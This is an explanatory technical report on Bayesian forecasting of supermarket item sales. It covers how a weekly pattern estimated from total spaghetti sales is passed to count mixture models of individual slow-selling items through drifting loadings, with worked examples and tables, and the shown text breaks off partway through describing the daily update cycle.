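# Shared seasonal factors in Bayesian forecasting of many related sales series

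## Why is one item's sales history a poor guide to its weekly pattern?

Bayesian forecasting of related sales series is a branch of time-series statistics that predicts the sales of many products at once and gives a probability for each possible outcome. A time series is a sequence of measurements at equal intervals, such as the number of packets of one brand of spaghetti a store sells each day. The forecaster holds a probability distribution for the quantities that drive sales and updates it as each day's figure arrives. The models in this report also link the products. An aggregate model of total sales estimates a factor the products share, usually the rise and fall of trade over the week. Each product also has its own item model, which uses the estimate of this shared factor as one of its inputs.

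*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (Berry and West, 2018) describes this design for a large US supermarket chain, using data from the retail analytics company 84.51°. Every day, the chain needed new forecasts for each item in each store for each of the next 14 days. Retailers that need so many forecasts usually model each item separately, because a joint statistical model of thousands of series takes too long to run. Each forecast then relies on one item's history, which for most items contains little data.

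### Daily sales in one store

Berry and West drew their examples from 179 pasta items in a single store, with daily records from July 2009 to July 2015. They summarised six spaghetti items, labelled A to F. The table below adds a last column to their figures, giving the share of days without a sale expected if sales followed a Poisson distribution with a constant mean equal to the item's average. The Poisson is the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and its variance equals its mean.

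| Item | Mean units a day | Median | Variance | Days with no sale | No-sale days under a constant Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 52.3% | 41% |
| B | 9.6 | 9 | 30.2 | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| C | 9.5 | 9 | 27.4 | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| D | 3.2 | 2 | 9.6 | 15.2% | 4% |
| E | 2.4 | 2 | 5.5 | 19.2% | 9% |
| F | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 90.7% | 90% |

Item B, the store's best-selling spaghetti, averaged fewer than ten packets a day, and Item F sold on roughly one day in eleven. Forecasters call a series with many zeros "intermittent demand", and they have treated it as a separate problem since at least the early 1970s. Berry and West consider series like these unsuited to the usual tools, such as exponential smoothing and models that assume bell-shaped errors.

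Five of the six items in the table have more empty days than a Poisson distribution with a constant mean would produce, and all six have a variance two to three times the mean. Some of that excess comes from price changes and busy Saturdays, which shift the mean, and some comes from shoppers who buy several packets at once. Berry, Helman and West (2018), in *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series*, examined three spaghetti items in later data from one store. They found averages of 1.44 to 1.53 units per transaction, with 1% to 1.6% of transactions involving five units or more. Bulk purchases are therefore rare, but a single one can double a slow item's sales for the week.

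### A regression whose coefficients drift

Every item model rests on the dynamic generalized linear model, or DGLM, which West, Harrison and Migon introduced in *Dynamic Generalized Linear Models and Bayesian Forecasting* (1985). An ordinary regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, with weights that stay fixed. A generalized linear model extends this to outcomes such as counts or yes/no events by placing the weighted sum on a suitable scale. The dynamic version also lets the weights change from day to day. Two equations define it:

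$$\lambda_t = \mathbf{F}_t'\boldsymbol{\theta}_t, \qquad \boldsymbol{\theta}_t = \mathbf{G}_t\boldsymbol{\theta}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\omega}_t .$$

In the first equation, $\mathbf{F}_t$ is the list of predictor values for day $t$, for instance the number 1 and the logarithm of the price. The state vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}_t$ holds the matching coefficients. The linear predictor $\lambda_t$ is the sum of each predictor times its coefficient. It equals $\log \mu_t$ for a Poisson count with mean $\mu_t$, and the logit, $\log[\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)]$, for a yes/no outcome with probability $\pi_t$. On the log scale, adding to $\lambda_t$ multiplies expected sales, so an increase of 0.18 raises them by about 20%, whatever the item's usual level.

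The second equation, the evolution equation, describes how the coefficients change over time. The matrix $\mathbf{G}_t$ describes any movement the forecaster knows in advance. It leaves a price coefficient unchanged, so today's best guess is yesterday's value. The term $\boldsymbol{\omega}_t$ is a random step, with mean zero and variance matrix $\mathbf{W}_t$, that lets the coefficients drift. Lavine, Cron and West (2020), in *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models*, observe that the exact distribution of this step is rarely of interest. The standard analysis uses only its mean and variance, and carries forward only a mean and a variance matrix for the coefficients.

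That leaves the size of $\mathbf{W}_t$ to settle. Durham University's *Discounting*, a set of lecture notes, calls it the hardest quantity in the model to specify, and most forecasters avoid specifying it directly. They choose a discount factor $\delta$, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose $\mathbf{P}_t$ is the variance matrix of the coefficients after the known movement and before the random step. Dividing by the discount factor gives the variance after the step:

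$$\mathbf{R}_t = \mathbf{P}_t/\delta, \qquad\text{which implies}\qquad \mathbf{W}_t = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\mathbf{P}_t .$$

A discount factor of 1 means the coefficients never change. At 0.99, the variance grows by about 1% a day before the next observation reduces it, and at 0.9 it grows by about 11%.

The discount factor $\delta$ also determines how long past observations influence the estimate. An exercise in *Q&A for Chapter 4*, a set of study notes on dynamic models, shows this for the simplest case, a single drifting level observed daily with error variance $v$. The precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance) is $v^{-1}(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \cdots)$, so each observation's weight is multiplied by $\delta$ every day. After a long run, the variance settles near $(1-\delta)v$, which is also the variance of a simple average of $1/(1-\delta)$ observations. A discount factor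 of 0.99 therefore gives a memory of about 100 days, and 0.999 a memory of about 1,000, however many years of data the retailer keeps.

Berry and West let each block of coefficients have its own discount factor, so that the level of sales can drift quickly while the weekly pattern drifts slowly. They describe 0.97 to 0.99 as typical and report that forecasts generally change little within that range. The documentation of PyBATS, Lavine's software package for these models, recommends 0.95 to 1. *Dynamic linear models with adaptive discounting* (2023), however, says that successful forecasting depends on the choice of factor, and proposes estimating it continually from recent one-day-ahead errors.

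### Whether anything sells, and how much

A single Poisson DGLM would understate the empty days of most items in the table. Berry and West therefore combined two DGLMs in a dynamic count mixture model, or DCMM. Let $y_t$ be the number of units sold on day $t$, and let $z_t$ equal 1 if anything sold and 0 otherwise. Then

$$y_t = z_t\,(1 + x_t), \qquad x_t \sim \text{Poisson}(\mu_t), \qquad z_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_t).$$

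Daily sales are modeled as zero on a day without a sale and as $1 + x_t$ units on any other day, where $x_t$ is a Poisson count. The one is added because a day with a sale has at least one unit, whereas a Poisson count can be zero. One dynamic generalized linear model (DGLM), on the logit scale, governs $\pi_t$, the probability of any sale. A second, on the log scale, governs $\mu_t$, the expected number of units beyond the first. Item A sold on 47.7% of days and averaged 0.9 units a day over all days. This implies about 1.89 units on a day with sales, so $\mu_t$ averages roughly 0.89.

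Each part has its own state vector, so a promotion can have a large effect on the chance that anyone buys the item and a small effect on how many packets are sold, or the reverse. PyBATS recommends the mixture for series with more zeros than a Poisson distribution predicts, which is common at low volumes. For an item like B, which sells on more than 98% of days, the yes/no part hardly matters.

The split leaves little data on quantity for slow sellers. A day without a sale doesn't show how many units sell when something does, so the Poisson part treats it as missing. Item F sells on about 34 days a year, or about five for each day of the week, and on most of those days it sells a single packet. Five Saturdays are very little evidence about a Saturday effect on quantity. The yes/no part uses all 365 days, but most have no sale, so Saturdays look much like other days.

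### Variation that no predictor explains

Berry and West tested this basic model on items A and B. They ran it through one year of data and then forecast 1 to 14 days ahead on each day of a second year. For item A, the forecast probabilities of a sale agreed well with how often sales occurred. The forecast ranges were slightly too wide, since the 50% intervals for the next day contained the outcome about 57% of the time. For item B, the ranges were too narrow at every horizon. Its sales sometimes jumped above 40 units, and the model underestimated the probability of such days.

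Their remedy is a daily random effect, an extra term $\zeta_t$ in the log mean of the Poisson part:

$$\log \mu_t = \mathbf{F}_t'\boldsymbol{\theta}_t + \zeta_t .$$

The random effect $\zeta_t$ represents whatever made a particular day unusual. It has mean zero and is independent from one day to the next, so it doesn't carry over to later days. A second discount factor, $\rho$, sets its variance. If $q_t$ is the variance of the linear predictor without the random effect, then $\zeta_t$ has variance $q_t(1-\rho)/\rho$ and the total variance is $q_t/\rho$. With $\rho = 1$ there is no random effect, and with $\rho = 0.2$ the total variance is five times $q_t$.

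In a plain Poisson DGLM, the forecast distribution for the next day is negative binomial, a count distribution with a longer tail than the Poisson. When $q_t$ is small, Berry and West show that its mean is about $e^{f_t}$, where $f_t$ is the expected linear predictor, and its variance is about $e^{f_t}(1 + e^{f_t}q_t/\rho)$. The mean does not depend on $\rho$. With $q_t = 0.01$, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to 0.2 raises the variance from 11 to 15 at an expected 10 units a day, but only from 1.01 to 1.05 at an expected 1 unit a day. The random effect therefore widens the forecast mainly for items that sell quickly, where the large jumps occur. With $\rho = 0.2$, Berry and West brought the coverage of item B's intervals close to the stated percentages.

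Lowering the discount factor $\delta$ allows lasting changes in a coefficient, while lowering the discount factor $\rho$ allows random effects that last only one day. These random effects account for excess variation in sales, but they make the weekly pattern harder to estimate. A high Saturday may be a one-day accident, so each day's count is weaker evidence about the coefficients.

### Six coefficients for a seven-day pattern

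An independent model, the baseline in all the comparisons with sharing, estimates the weekly pattern of an item from that item's sales alone. The obvious way to do this would be one coefficient per weekday. Berry and West use an equivalent form built from waves, called Fourier terms. Their predictor list for each part of the DCMM is

$$\mathbf{F}_t' = (1,\ \log \text{price}_t,\ 1, 0,\ 1, 0,\ 1, 0).$$

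The last six entries belong to three pairs of coefficients. Pair $j$ describes a wave that completes $j$ cycles in a week, for $j = 1, 2, 3$. Each day the evolution matrix rotates the pair through an angle $\alpha_j = 2\pi j/7$. Apart from the random step, today's values $(a_j, b_j)$ become tomorrow

$$\left(a_j\cos\alpha_j + b_j\sin\alpha_j,\ \ b_j\cos\alpha_j - a_j\sin\alpha_j\right).$$

The entries 1, 0 in the predictor list mean that only the first member of each pair contributes to today's sales. The second is there to produce the right value tomorrow. If no random steps occur, the day-of-week effect $k$ days ahead is

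$$s_{t+k} = \sum_{j=1}^{3}\left[a_j\cos(2\pi jk/7) + b_j\sin(2\pi jk/7)\right].$$

Every pair returns to its starting point after seven days, so the pattern repeats weekly. The seven daily effects sum to zero, which keeps them separate from the general level of sales. Six coefficients are enough because any six effects determine the seventh. Harvey (2006), in *Seasonality and unobserved components models*, points out that for a fixed pattern, a full set of such waves gives exactly the same estimates as indicator variables for the separate seasons under the same zero-sum rule. The waves therefore impose no smoothness and can reproduce a sharp Saturday peak as readily as a gradual rise and fall over the week.

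The two parts of the DCMM have separate coefficients, so an independent model must estimate twelve seasonal coefficients per item, plus two levels and two price effects. Berry and colleagues use the same three pairs of seasonal coefficients in their later study and add a promotion indicator. Both studies set the discount factor for the seasonal coefficients at 0.99 in the Poisson part and 0.999 in the yes/no part.

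A worked example in PyBATS's *Sales Forecasting* (2019) uses simulated sales of one item and converts the six coefficients back into an effect for each day of the week. Monday to Thursday have effects of about −0.1 to −0.2 on the log scale, or sales 10% to 20% below the average day. Saturday and Sunday are 30% to 40% above average, and Friday is close to average. The graph of these effects omits the first 200 days because the estimates need time to settle. The item sold 15, 13, 6, 2 and 6 units on its first five days, a far more informative record than that of item A or F.

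### How far low sales blur the pattern

A short calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers, gives an idea of the scale of the difficulty. Suppose an item's Saturday sales follow a Poisson distribution with mean $m$, and the forecaster estimates $m$ by averaging $n$ Saturdays. The average has variance $m/n$. Taking logarithms divides the standard error by $m$, approximately, so the logarithm of the estimated mean has a standard error of

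$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} .$$

The product $nm$ is the expected number of units sold across all those Saturdays. Precision depends on the number of units sold, which is small for an item that rarely sells, even over a long record.

Suppose that Saturday sales are truly 20% above the usual level, a difference of 0.18 on the log scale. The table shows the standard error of the average after half a year ($n = 26$) for four of the pasta items and for a hypothetical aggregate that sells 60 units a day. The last column gives the number of weeks before the 20% rise is twice the standard error, a common rough threshold for telling an effect from chance.

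| Mean units a day | Standard error after 26 weeks | Weeks until a 20% rise equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (item F) | 0.62 | about 1,200 |
| 0.9 (item A) | 0.21 | 134 |
| 3.2 (item D) | 0.11 | 38 |
| 9.6 (item B) | 0.063 | 13 |
| 60 (aggregate) | 0.025 | 2 |

For item A, the standard error of 0.21 is larger than the rise. In half a year of data, Saturday could easily look like an average day or like one with 50% more sales than average. In the aggregate, the same rise is more than seven standard errors, so it is easy to detect. For item F, the formula is not even a good approximation, because we would expect only two or three sales in total over 26 Saturdays, with a 7% chance of none.

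Estimates for the slow items are less certain than these figures suggest. Item A's variance is twice its mean, which alone raises its standard error from 0.21 to about 0.29. The discount factor also limits how much a longer history can help. With a memory of 100 days, the estimate of a Saturday effect effectively uses about 14 Saturdays, and under the simple Poisson assumption item A's standard error never falls much below 0.28. Waiting the 134 weeks in the table would not help unless the forecaster also moved the discount factor much closer to 1, losing the ability to follow a changing pattern.

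The aggregate has excess variation too. Adding up many items averages out chance events that affect them separately, such as one shopper's bulk purchase, but not a snowstorm that empties the store and lowers every item's sales at once. Even if the aggregate's variance were three times its mean, though, its standard error after half a year would be about 0.044, a quarter of the Saturday rise.

### What borrowing costs

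Berry and West attribute the weekly pattern largely to the number of customers in the store. A busy Saturday brings more potential buyers past every shelf. If all the items share that cause, its effect is far clearer in total sales than in any one item's sales. The item models can therefore use the aggregate pattern, an approach statisticians call borrowing strength.

How much an item gains from borrowing depends on how closely its own pattern follows the total. In the figures above, an estimate from item A's own sales has a typical error of 0.21. If the forecaster substitutes the aggregate's Saturday effect, the noise falls to 0.025, but any true difference between item A and the aggregate becomes an error. Substitution gives the smaller squared error on average as long as that difference is below about 0.2 on the log scale, meaning that the item's true Saturday multiplier is within roughly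 20% of the aggregate's. Most items sold to the same customers might well fall within that range. For item B, whose own estimate has a typical error of only 0.063, the limit is about 6%, so a modest difference in its customers' habits would make borrowing harmful. Berry and West likewise expected sharing to help less for items that sell well, because the patterns of those items are already visible.

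Items differ in their weekly patterns. West (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Multivariate Time Series*, plotted the estimated weekly patterns of two pasta items over a year against the pattern in total pasta sales, and the item patterns varied around the common one. Shared-factor models allow for this by giving each item a loading, a coefficient that stretches or shrinks the common pattern and can drift over time. A single loading can make an item's weekend peak half as high as the store's, but it cannot move the peak to another day. If a lunch product sells mainly from Monday to Friday in a store whose trade peaks on Saturday, the store's pattern would still forecast it poorly. A longer record of total sales would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the store's pattern more precise.

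## How does a shared factor enter each item's forecast?

A shared-factor model removes the weekly pattern from the item's own regression and brings it back as a predictor that another model has estimated. Berry and West write the linear predictor of item $i$ on day $t$ as

$$\lambda_{i,t} = \boldsymbol{\gamma}_{i,t}'\,\mathbf{f}_{i,t} + \boldsymbol{\beta}_{i,t}'\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_t .$$

The term $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_{i,t}'\mathbf{f}_{i,t}$ is specific to the item. The list $\mathbf{f}_{i,t}$ holds the item's predictors, which for pasta are the number 1 and the logarithm of its price. Their coefficients in $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_{i,t}$ are a level and a price effect. The shared factor $\boldsymbol{\phi}_t$ has no subscript $i$ because every item model receives the same value on the same day. The loading $\boldsymbol{\beta}_{i,t}$ has both subscripts, so the response can differ between items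 and drift over time. If the items share several influences, $\boldsymbol{\phi}_t$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_{i,t}$ are lists. With a single weekly factor, the last term is the item's loading times today's day-of-week effect.

The item model with the shared factor is still a DGLM. Stacking $\mathbf{f}_{i,t}$ on $\boldsymbol{\phi}_t$ gives one list of predictors, and stacking $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_{i,t}$ on $\boldsymbol{\beta}_{i,t}$ gives one state vector, so the factor is a predictor in the regression, like the price. The retailer knows the price but has only an estimate of the factor from the aggregate model, and the item forecast must allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. Given a value of the factor, the item models can be run separately, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of items.

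### A loading for each part of the item model

Berry and West put the weekly factor in both parts of the item model, the chance of a sale and the number of units beyond the first:

$$\text{logit}\,\pi_{i,t} = \boldsymbol{\gamma}_{i,t}^{0\prime}\,\mathbf{f}_{i,t} + \beta_{i,t}^{0}\,\phi_t, \qquad \log \mu_{i,t} = \boldsymbol{\gamma}_{i,t}^{+\prime}\,\mathbf{f}_{i,t} + \beta_{i,t}^{+}\,\phi_t .$$

Both equations use the same value of $\phi_t$, but each has its own loading, $\beta^0_{i,t}$ or $\beta^+_{i,t}$. A crowd of Saturday shoppers makes it more likely that somebody buys a slow-selling item and also raises the number of packets sold, but the two effects may differ in strength. The equations also use different scales. Adding 0.30 to a log mean multiplies the mean by 1.35, whatever its level. Adding 0.30 to a logit raises a probability of 50% to 57%, but a probability of 98% only to 98.5%.

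The later study models purchases and the size of each purchase separately. Berry and colleagues say that a shared weekly pattern is particularly relevant in the Poisson part of the model, though any part could include one. They model purchase size with only a level and a promotion effect, so a busy day increases the number of purchases but not the number of packets in each.

With one weekly factor, each of the two parts of a pasta item's model has three coefficients: a level, a price effect and a loading. The whole model has six coefficients, compared with sixteen in the independent model, because two loadings replace twelve seasonal coefficients.

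### The aggregate model for spaghetti

Berry and West fitted the shared-factor model to 17 spaghetti items in one store. Their aggregate model describes the logarithm of the store's total spaghetti sales, $T_t$:

$$\log T_t = \text{level}_t + b_t \times \text{price}_t + \text{weekly effect}_t + \text{yearly effect}_t + \nu_t, \qquad \nu_t \sim N(0, v_t).$$

Here $\text{price}_t$ is the scaled logarithm of the average spaghetti price. This is a normal dynamic linear model, meaning a dynamic regression with normally distributed errors. Normal errors suit the logarithm of a large total but not a count that is often zero. The logarithm also puts the total on the same scale as $\log \mu_{i,t}$, so a weekly effect of 0.30 means a 35% increase in both the total and $\mu_{i,t}$.

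The level follows a trend whose slope can change. The weekly effect has three pairs of Fourier coefficients, as in an independent item model, and the yearly effect has two more pairs, for waves that complete one and two cycles in 365 days. The error variance $v_t$ also changes over time, so a run of large errors widens the model's margins of error, including the one around the weekly effect. The table lists each discount factor and its approximate memory, $1/(1-\delta)$.

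| Model | Component | Coefficients | Discount factor | Memory in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Level and slope | 2 | 0.995 | 200 |
| Aggregate | Average price | 1 | 0.995 | 200 |
| Aggregate | Weekly pattern | 6 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| Aggregate | Yearly pattern | 4 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| Aggregate | Error variance | – | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| Item, yes/no part | Level, price, loading | 3 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
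| Item, Poisson part | Level, price, loading | 3 | 0.99 | 100 |

The item models receive only the weekly effect. The other components help separate that effect from other influences on sales. Without the price term, for example, a promotion that ran over a few weekends could be mistaken for a stronger Saturday effect. The yearly waves can add little in this study because the analysis covers 200 days, and in just over half a year a slow seasonal rise looks much like a trend. That confusion should barely affect the weekly estimate, since the weekly pattern repeats about 28 times in the same period.

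The discount factors let the store's weekly pattern change very slowly, while an item's response in the Poisson part can change over a few months. The Poisson part also has the daily random effect, and Berry and West varied its discount factor $\rho$ from 0.4 to 1. In their model, the level, price effect and loading change from day to day only by random steps, and the weekly rotation happens only in the aggregate model.

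Berry and West stress that the factor could come from any model that tracks store traffic, and they chose total spaghetti sales as a simple case. West describes the aggregate as sales of all pasta items. That total is larger and steadier, but its buyers may resemble spaghetti buyers less closely. Berry and colleagues replaced total units with the total number of spaghetti purchases, keeping the same components and discount factors. A customer who buys twenty packets of one brand then adds one to the total instead of twenty, so the total is closer to a count of shoppers.

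### From six coefficients to today's effect

The aggregate model stores the weekly pattern as three pairs of coefficients, $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_2,b_2)$ and $(a_3,b_3)$, while the item models need one number a day. The sum of cosines and sines that gives an independent model its effect $k$ days ahead does the conversion here too. Setting $k$ to each value from 0 to 6 gives the seven day effects, starting with today's. For today, $k = 0$, every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so

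$$\phi_t = a_1 + a_2 + a_3 .$$

The coefficients are uncertain, so their sum $\phi_t$ is too. Its variance is the sum of the coefficients' three variances plus twice the sum of their three covariances. The other six effects are also weighted sums of the coefficients, so the coefficients' full variance matrix gives the uncertainty of all seven effects and the correlations between them.

PyBATS's *Seasonal Components for a DGLM* lists the seven effects for a simulated sales series as multipliers, from 0.84 on Tuesday to 1.35 on Saturday. Their logarithms are 0.300 for Saturday, 0.282 for Sunday, −0.121 for Monday, −0.178 for Tuesday, −0.125 for Wednesday, −0.160 for Thursday and 0.003 for Friday, and they sum to zero. Suppose an aggregate model produced this pattern and today is Saturday. Working backwards from the seven effects gives the six coefficients below.

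| Pair | $a_j$ | $b_j$ | Contribution on Saturday | Contribution on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one cycle a week) | 0.232 | 0.067 | 0.232 | 0.197 |
| 2 (two cycles) | 0.086 | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| 3 (three cycles) | −0.018 | 0.011 | −0.018 | 0.021 |
| Sum, the day's factor | | | 0.300 | 0.282 |

The Saturday column repeats the $a_j$. For Sunday, each pair contributes $a_j\cos(2\pi j/7) + b_j\sin(2\pi j/7)$, which for the first pair is $0.232 \times 0.623 + 0.067 \times 0.782 = 0.197$. The slow wave accounts for most of the weekend peak, and the faster waves adjust its shape. A two-week forecast needs fourteen values of the factor. The expected values cycle through the seven effects twice, and the uncertainty around them grows a little each day as possible random steps accumulate.

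### What a factor of 0.30 does to expected sales

Item D, from the store's spaghetti range, sold on 84.8% of days and averaged 3.2 packets a day. It therefore averaged 3.77 packets on days with a sale, so $\mu$, the expected number of units beyond the first, is about 2.77. If these figures describe a day on which the factor is zero, and the item has the same loading of 1.5 in both parts of the model, then a Saturday with $\phi_t = 0.30$ adds $1.5 \times 0.30 = 0.45$ to each linear predictor. This multiplies both the odds of a sale and $\mu$ by $e^{0.45} = 1.57$. Expected sales for the day are $\pi(1+\mu)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of a sale.

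| Loading | Added to each linear predictor | Probability of a sale | Units beyond the first, $\mu$ | Units on a day with a sale | Expected sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.8% | 2.77 | 3.77 | 3.20 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 86.6% | 3.22 | 4.22 | 3.66 | +14% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 88.3% | 3.74 | 4.74 | 4.19 | +31% |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 89.7% | 4.35 | 5.35 | 4.80 | +50% |

With a loading of 1, expected sales of item D rise by only 31% when the store total rises by 35%. Much of the gap comes from the shift of one in the count mixture model. On a day with a sale, the factor multiplies $\mu$, the units beyond the first, but not the first unit. Expected sales on such a day rise from 3.77 to 4.74, or 26%, and the higher chance of a sale accounts for the rest of the 31% increase. A forecaster who multiplied 3.20 by 1.35 would expect 4.32 packets instead of 4.19. The error is small for one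 item on one day, but it would recur on every busy day.

The loading also scales the factor's effect on quiet days, when the factor is negative. On a Tuesday with a factor of −0.178, a loading of 0.5 lowers both the odds of a sale and $\mu$ by about 9%, and a loading of 1.5 lowers them by about 23%. An item with a loading of zero has no weekly pattern, and one with a negative loading sells best when the store is quiet.

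### How to read a loading

Berry and West expect a loading close to one when the effects on an item resemble those in the aggregate model. In a count mixture model this needs some qualification. Suppose that an item's demand is exactly Poisson and that its mean $m$ rises and falls in strict proportion to the store's total. The probability of a sale is $1 - e^{-m}$, its logit is $\log(e^m - 1)$, and for small changes the logit moves $m/(1-e^{-m})$ times as far as $\log m$. A similar calculation gives the response of $\log\mu$. The loadings of an item that follows the store perfectly would therefore be:

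| Mean units a day | Loading in the yes/no part | Loading in the Poisson part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.11 |

In the Poisson part, it is still fair to describe the loading as close to one. In the yes/no part, that is true only for very slow sellers. For a fast seller, a loading of 1 would mean that the chance of a day without sales responds less to store traffic than it would if expected sales were proportional to traffic. This does little harm to the forecast, because a fast seller has hardly any days without sales. But it can mislead anyone comparing loadings to see which items follow the shared pattern, which is another reason to let the two parts have separate loadings.

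A loading is also uncertain, particularly for the slow-selling items that most need help. Each day's evidence about it is proportional to the square of that day's factor. In the simulated week above, Saturday and Sunday supply about two-thirds of the evidence and Friday supplies almost none. For a Poisson item with that pattern, half a year of data would give the loading a standard error of about 0.1 for item B (9.6 packets a day), 0.2 for item D (3.2), 0.4 for item A (0.9) and 1.2 for item F (0.1). Item A's loading could not be reliably estimated as 0.5 rather than 1. Even so, an error of 0.4 in the loading produces an error of only 0.12 in the Saturday effect, compared with 0.21 when that effect is estimated from the item's Saturdays alone. The error is smaller because the loading is estimated from all seven days of the week.

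With so little data, the starting value matters. For the yes/no part, Berry and colleagues set the prior mean of every coefficient except the level to zero, with a variance of one. An item's loading in that part therefore starts at zero, meaning no weekly pattern, and rises only if the item's own sales support it. By a rough calculation, if the true loading were 1, the average estimate after half a year would be about 0.6 for an item like A and under 0.4 for an item like F. Starting the loading at one would assume that the item follows the store's pattern unless its own sales indicate otherwise, which is closer to the usual idea of borrowing strength.

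Both the factor and the loadings can change over time. If the whole store's trade shifts from Saturday to Sunday, the aggregate model revises $\phi_t$, and the loadings need not change. A brand's loading rises if it becomes a weekend purchase while the rest do not. A loading that climbs from 0.8 to 1.2 over a year means that the item's weekly pattern has become stronger relative to that of the total. For a slow seller, a change of that size is hard to distinguish from noise, given the standard errors above.

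### One loading or seven

With a single loading, an item's Saturday and Sunday effects in the simulated pattern above stay in the ratio 0.300 to 0.282, whatever the loading's value. The loading can also hide a difference in shape. If an item matches the aggregate from Monday to Friday but has a Saturday effect of 0.45 and a Sunday effect of 0.13, the least-squares loading for its seven effects is 1.01. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the item follows the store almost exactly, but the model would forecast its Saturday sales about 14% too low and its Sunday sales about 17% too high.

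Lavine and colleagues gave each item a separate coefficient for every day of the week, in a model of two soda items in one grocery store. Their aggregate model is again a normal dynamic linear model, fitted to the logarithm of total soda sales. An example in PyBATS's *latent factor*, a page of the software's documentation, shows how the arrangement works. The weekly factor becomes a list of seven numbers, one for each weekday. On any given day, the entry for that weekday holds the day's effect and the other six are zero. In the example's simulated store, the entry is −0.06 on the first day of the forecast, 0.15 on the next and 0.29 on the day after, each in its own position. If $d$ is today's weekday, the shared term in the linear predictor is

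$$\beta_{i,d,t}\,\phi_t ,$$

and each weekday has its own loading. An item can now have a strong Saturday and an ordinary Sunday. If all seven loadings are equal, the model is the same as before.

With this flexibility, sharing no longer reduces the number of coefficients to estimate. Seven loadings in each of two parts make fourteen coefficients, two more than the Fourier coefficients of an independent model. The item's level and seven loadings are eight numbers describing seven weekday averages, so many combinations fit equally well and the choice among them depends on the prior distribution. Any gain over an independent model then comes from starting values that favour the store's pattern. Soda may sell fast enough to justify the added flexibility. It seems harder to justify for an item that sells one day in eleven, but the study cannot show whether it is worthwhile, because Lavine and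 colleagues designed it to compare methods of computation.

The seven loadings also work poorly for days on which the total has almost no seasonal effect, because each loading multiplies that effect. In the PyBATS example, one day of the week has an effect of only 0.03. An item whose sales rise by a third on that day would need a loading of about 10, which is unlikely under a prior centred near one with moderate variance.

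Letting the loadings drift also becomes harder. A discount factor below 1 increases the variance of a coefficient every day, but new data on a given weekday's loading arrive only once a week. The problem is much worse for holidays, which account for ten of the entries in the PyBATS example, alongside seven for weekdays and one for total sales. At a discount factor of 0.99, the variance of a holiday's coefficient grows 39-fold between one year's holiday and the next, so nearly all the information from earlier years is lost. PyBATS therefore treats all these loadings as constant by not discounting them, though it mentions the alternative of a separate discount factor for each one. Estimates of constant loadings can still move as new sales refine them, so a plotted line that rises over several months does not by itself show that the item's response has changed.

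### The top-down idea behind the model

Retailers were passing information from totals to items long before these models. *International Journal of Production Research* published *Top-down versus bottom-up forecasting strategies* (1988), which defines top-down forecasting as predicting the demand for a whole class of items and then giving each item a percentage of it. Bottom-up forecasting predicts every item separately. On a log scale, the top-down rule for an item with share $p_i$ is

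$$\log(\text{item forecast}) = \log p_i + \log(\text{forecast of the total}).$$

This is a shared-factor equation in which the loading is exactly one and the factor is the entire forecast of the total. The item inherits the total's trend, price response and seasonal pattern without adjustment. Kahn objects in *Revisiting Top-Down Versus Bottom-Up Forecasting* that the method assumes a single seasonal pattern fits the total and all its parts, which is often untrue, and suggests a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up forecasting as a possible solution.

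Berry and West's model is a hybrid of this kind. Each item's model estimates the level and price effect from the item's own sales and takes only the day-of-week effect from the total, with a loading that the item's sales can alter. Berry and West trace the approach to section 16.3 of West and Harrison's textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (1997), which treats a forecast from outside a model as information on which the model can condition. The textbook's examples are simple linear models with normal errors. Berry and West extended the idea to counts, and they pass each item a full distribution for the factor instead of a single figure, so uncertainty about the store's pattern widens the forecast for every item that uses it. Unlike the usual dynamic factor model, which infers its factors from the item series, theirs estimates the factor in a model of the total.

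Modelers can choose how much of the total to pass down. The soda model of Lavine and colleagues is closer to the traditional method because its factor includes the forecast of total sales as well as weekday and holiday effects. Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue*, pass down the estimated effects of discounts instead of a weekly pattern.

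Under the traditional rule, the item forecasts sum to the forecast of the total because the percentages sum to 100. The shared-factor model does not guarantee this. Each item has its own level, so the 17 spaghetti forecasts may not sum to the aggregate model's forecast of spaghetti sales. A retailer that plans shelf stock from the item forecasts and deliveries from the total would have to reconcile the two in a separate step.

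## How are the factor and the item models updated each day?

Every evening, the models are updated with the store's latest sales figures and then used to forecast the next two weeks. The aggregate model has normal errors, so the Kalman filter, a standard set of exact equations, can update its coefficients. The item models need an approximation because they describe counts and yes/no outcomes, which are not normally distributed. If the shared factor were known, as the price is, this approximation would take one short calculation per item. Because the factor is uncertain, Berry and West repeat the calculation for many possible values of it.

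### One day in an item model with a known factor

Before day $t$, each part of an item model holds a mean vector $\mathbf{m}_{t-1}$ and a variance matrix $\mathbf{C}_{t-1}$ for its coefficients. Berry and West set out the cycle that produces the next day's values:

1. Carry the coefficients forward. Their mean becomes $\mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{G}_t\mathbf{m}_{t-1}$. Their variance becomes $\mathbf{R}_t$, the sum of $\mathbf{G}_t\mathbf{C}_{t-1}\mathbf{G}_t'$ from the known movement and $\mathbf{W}_t$ from the random step.
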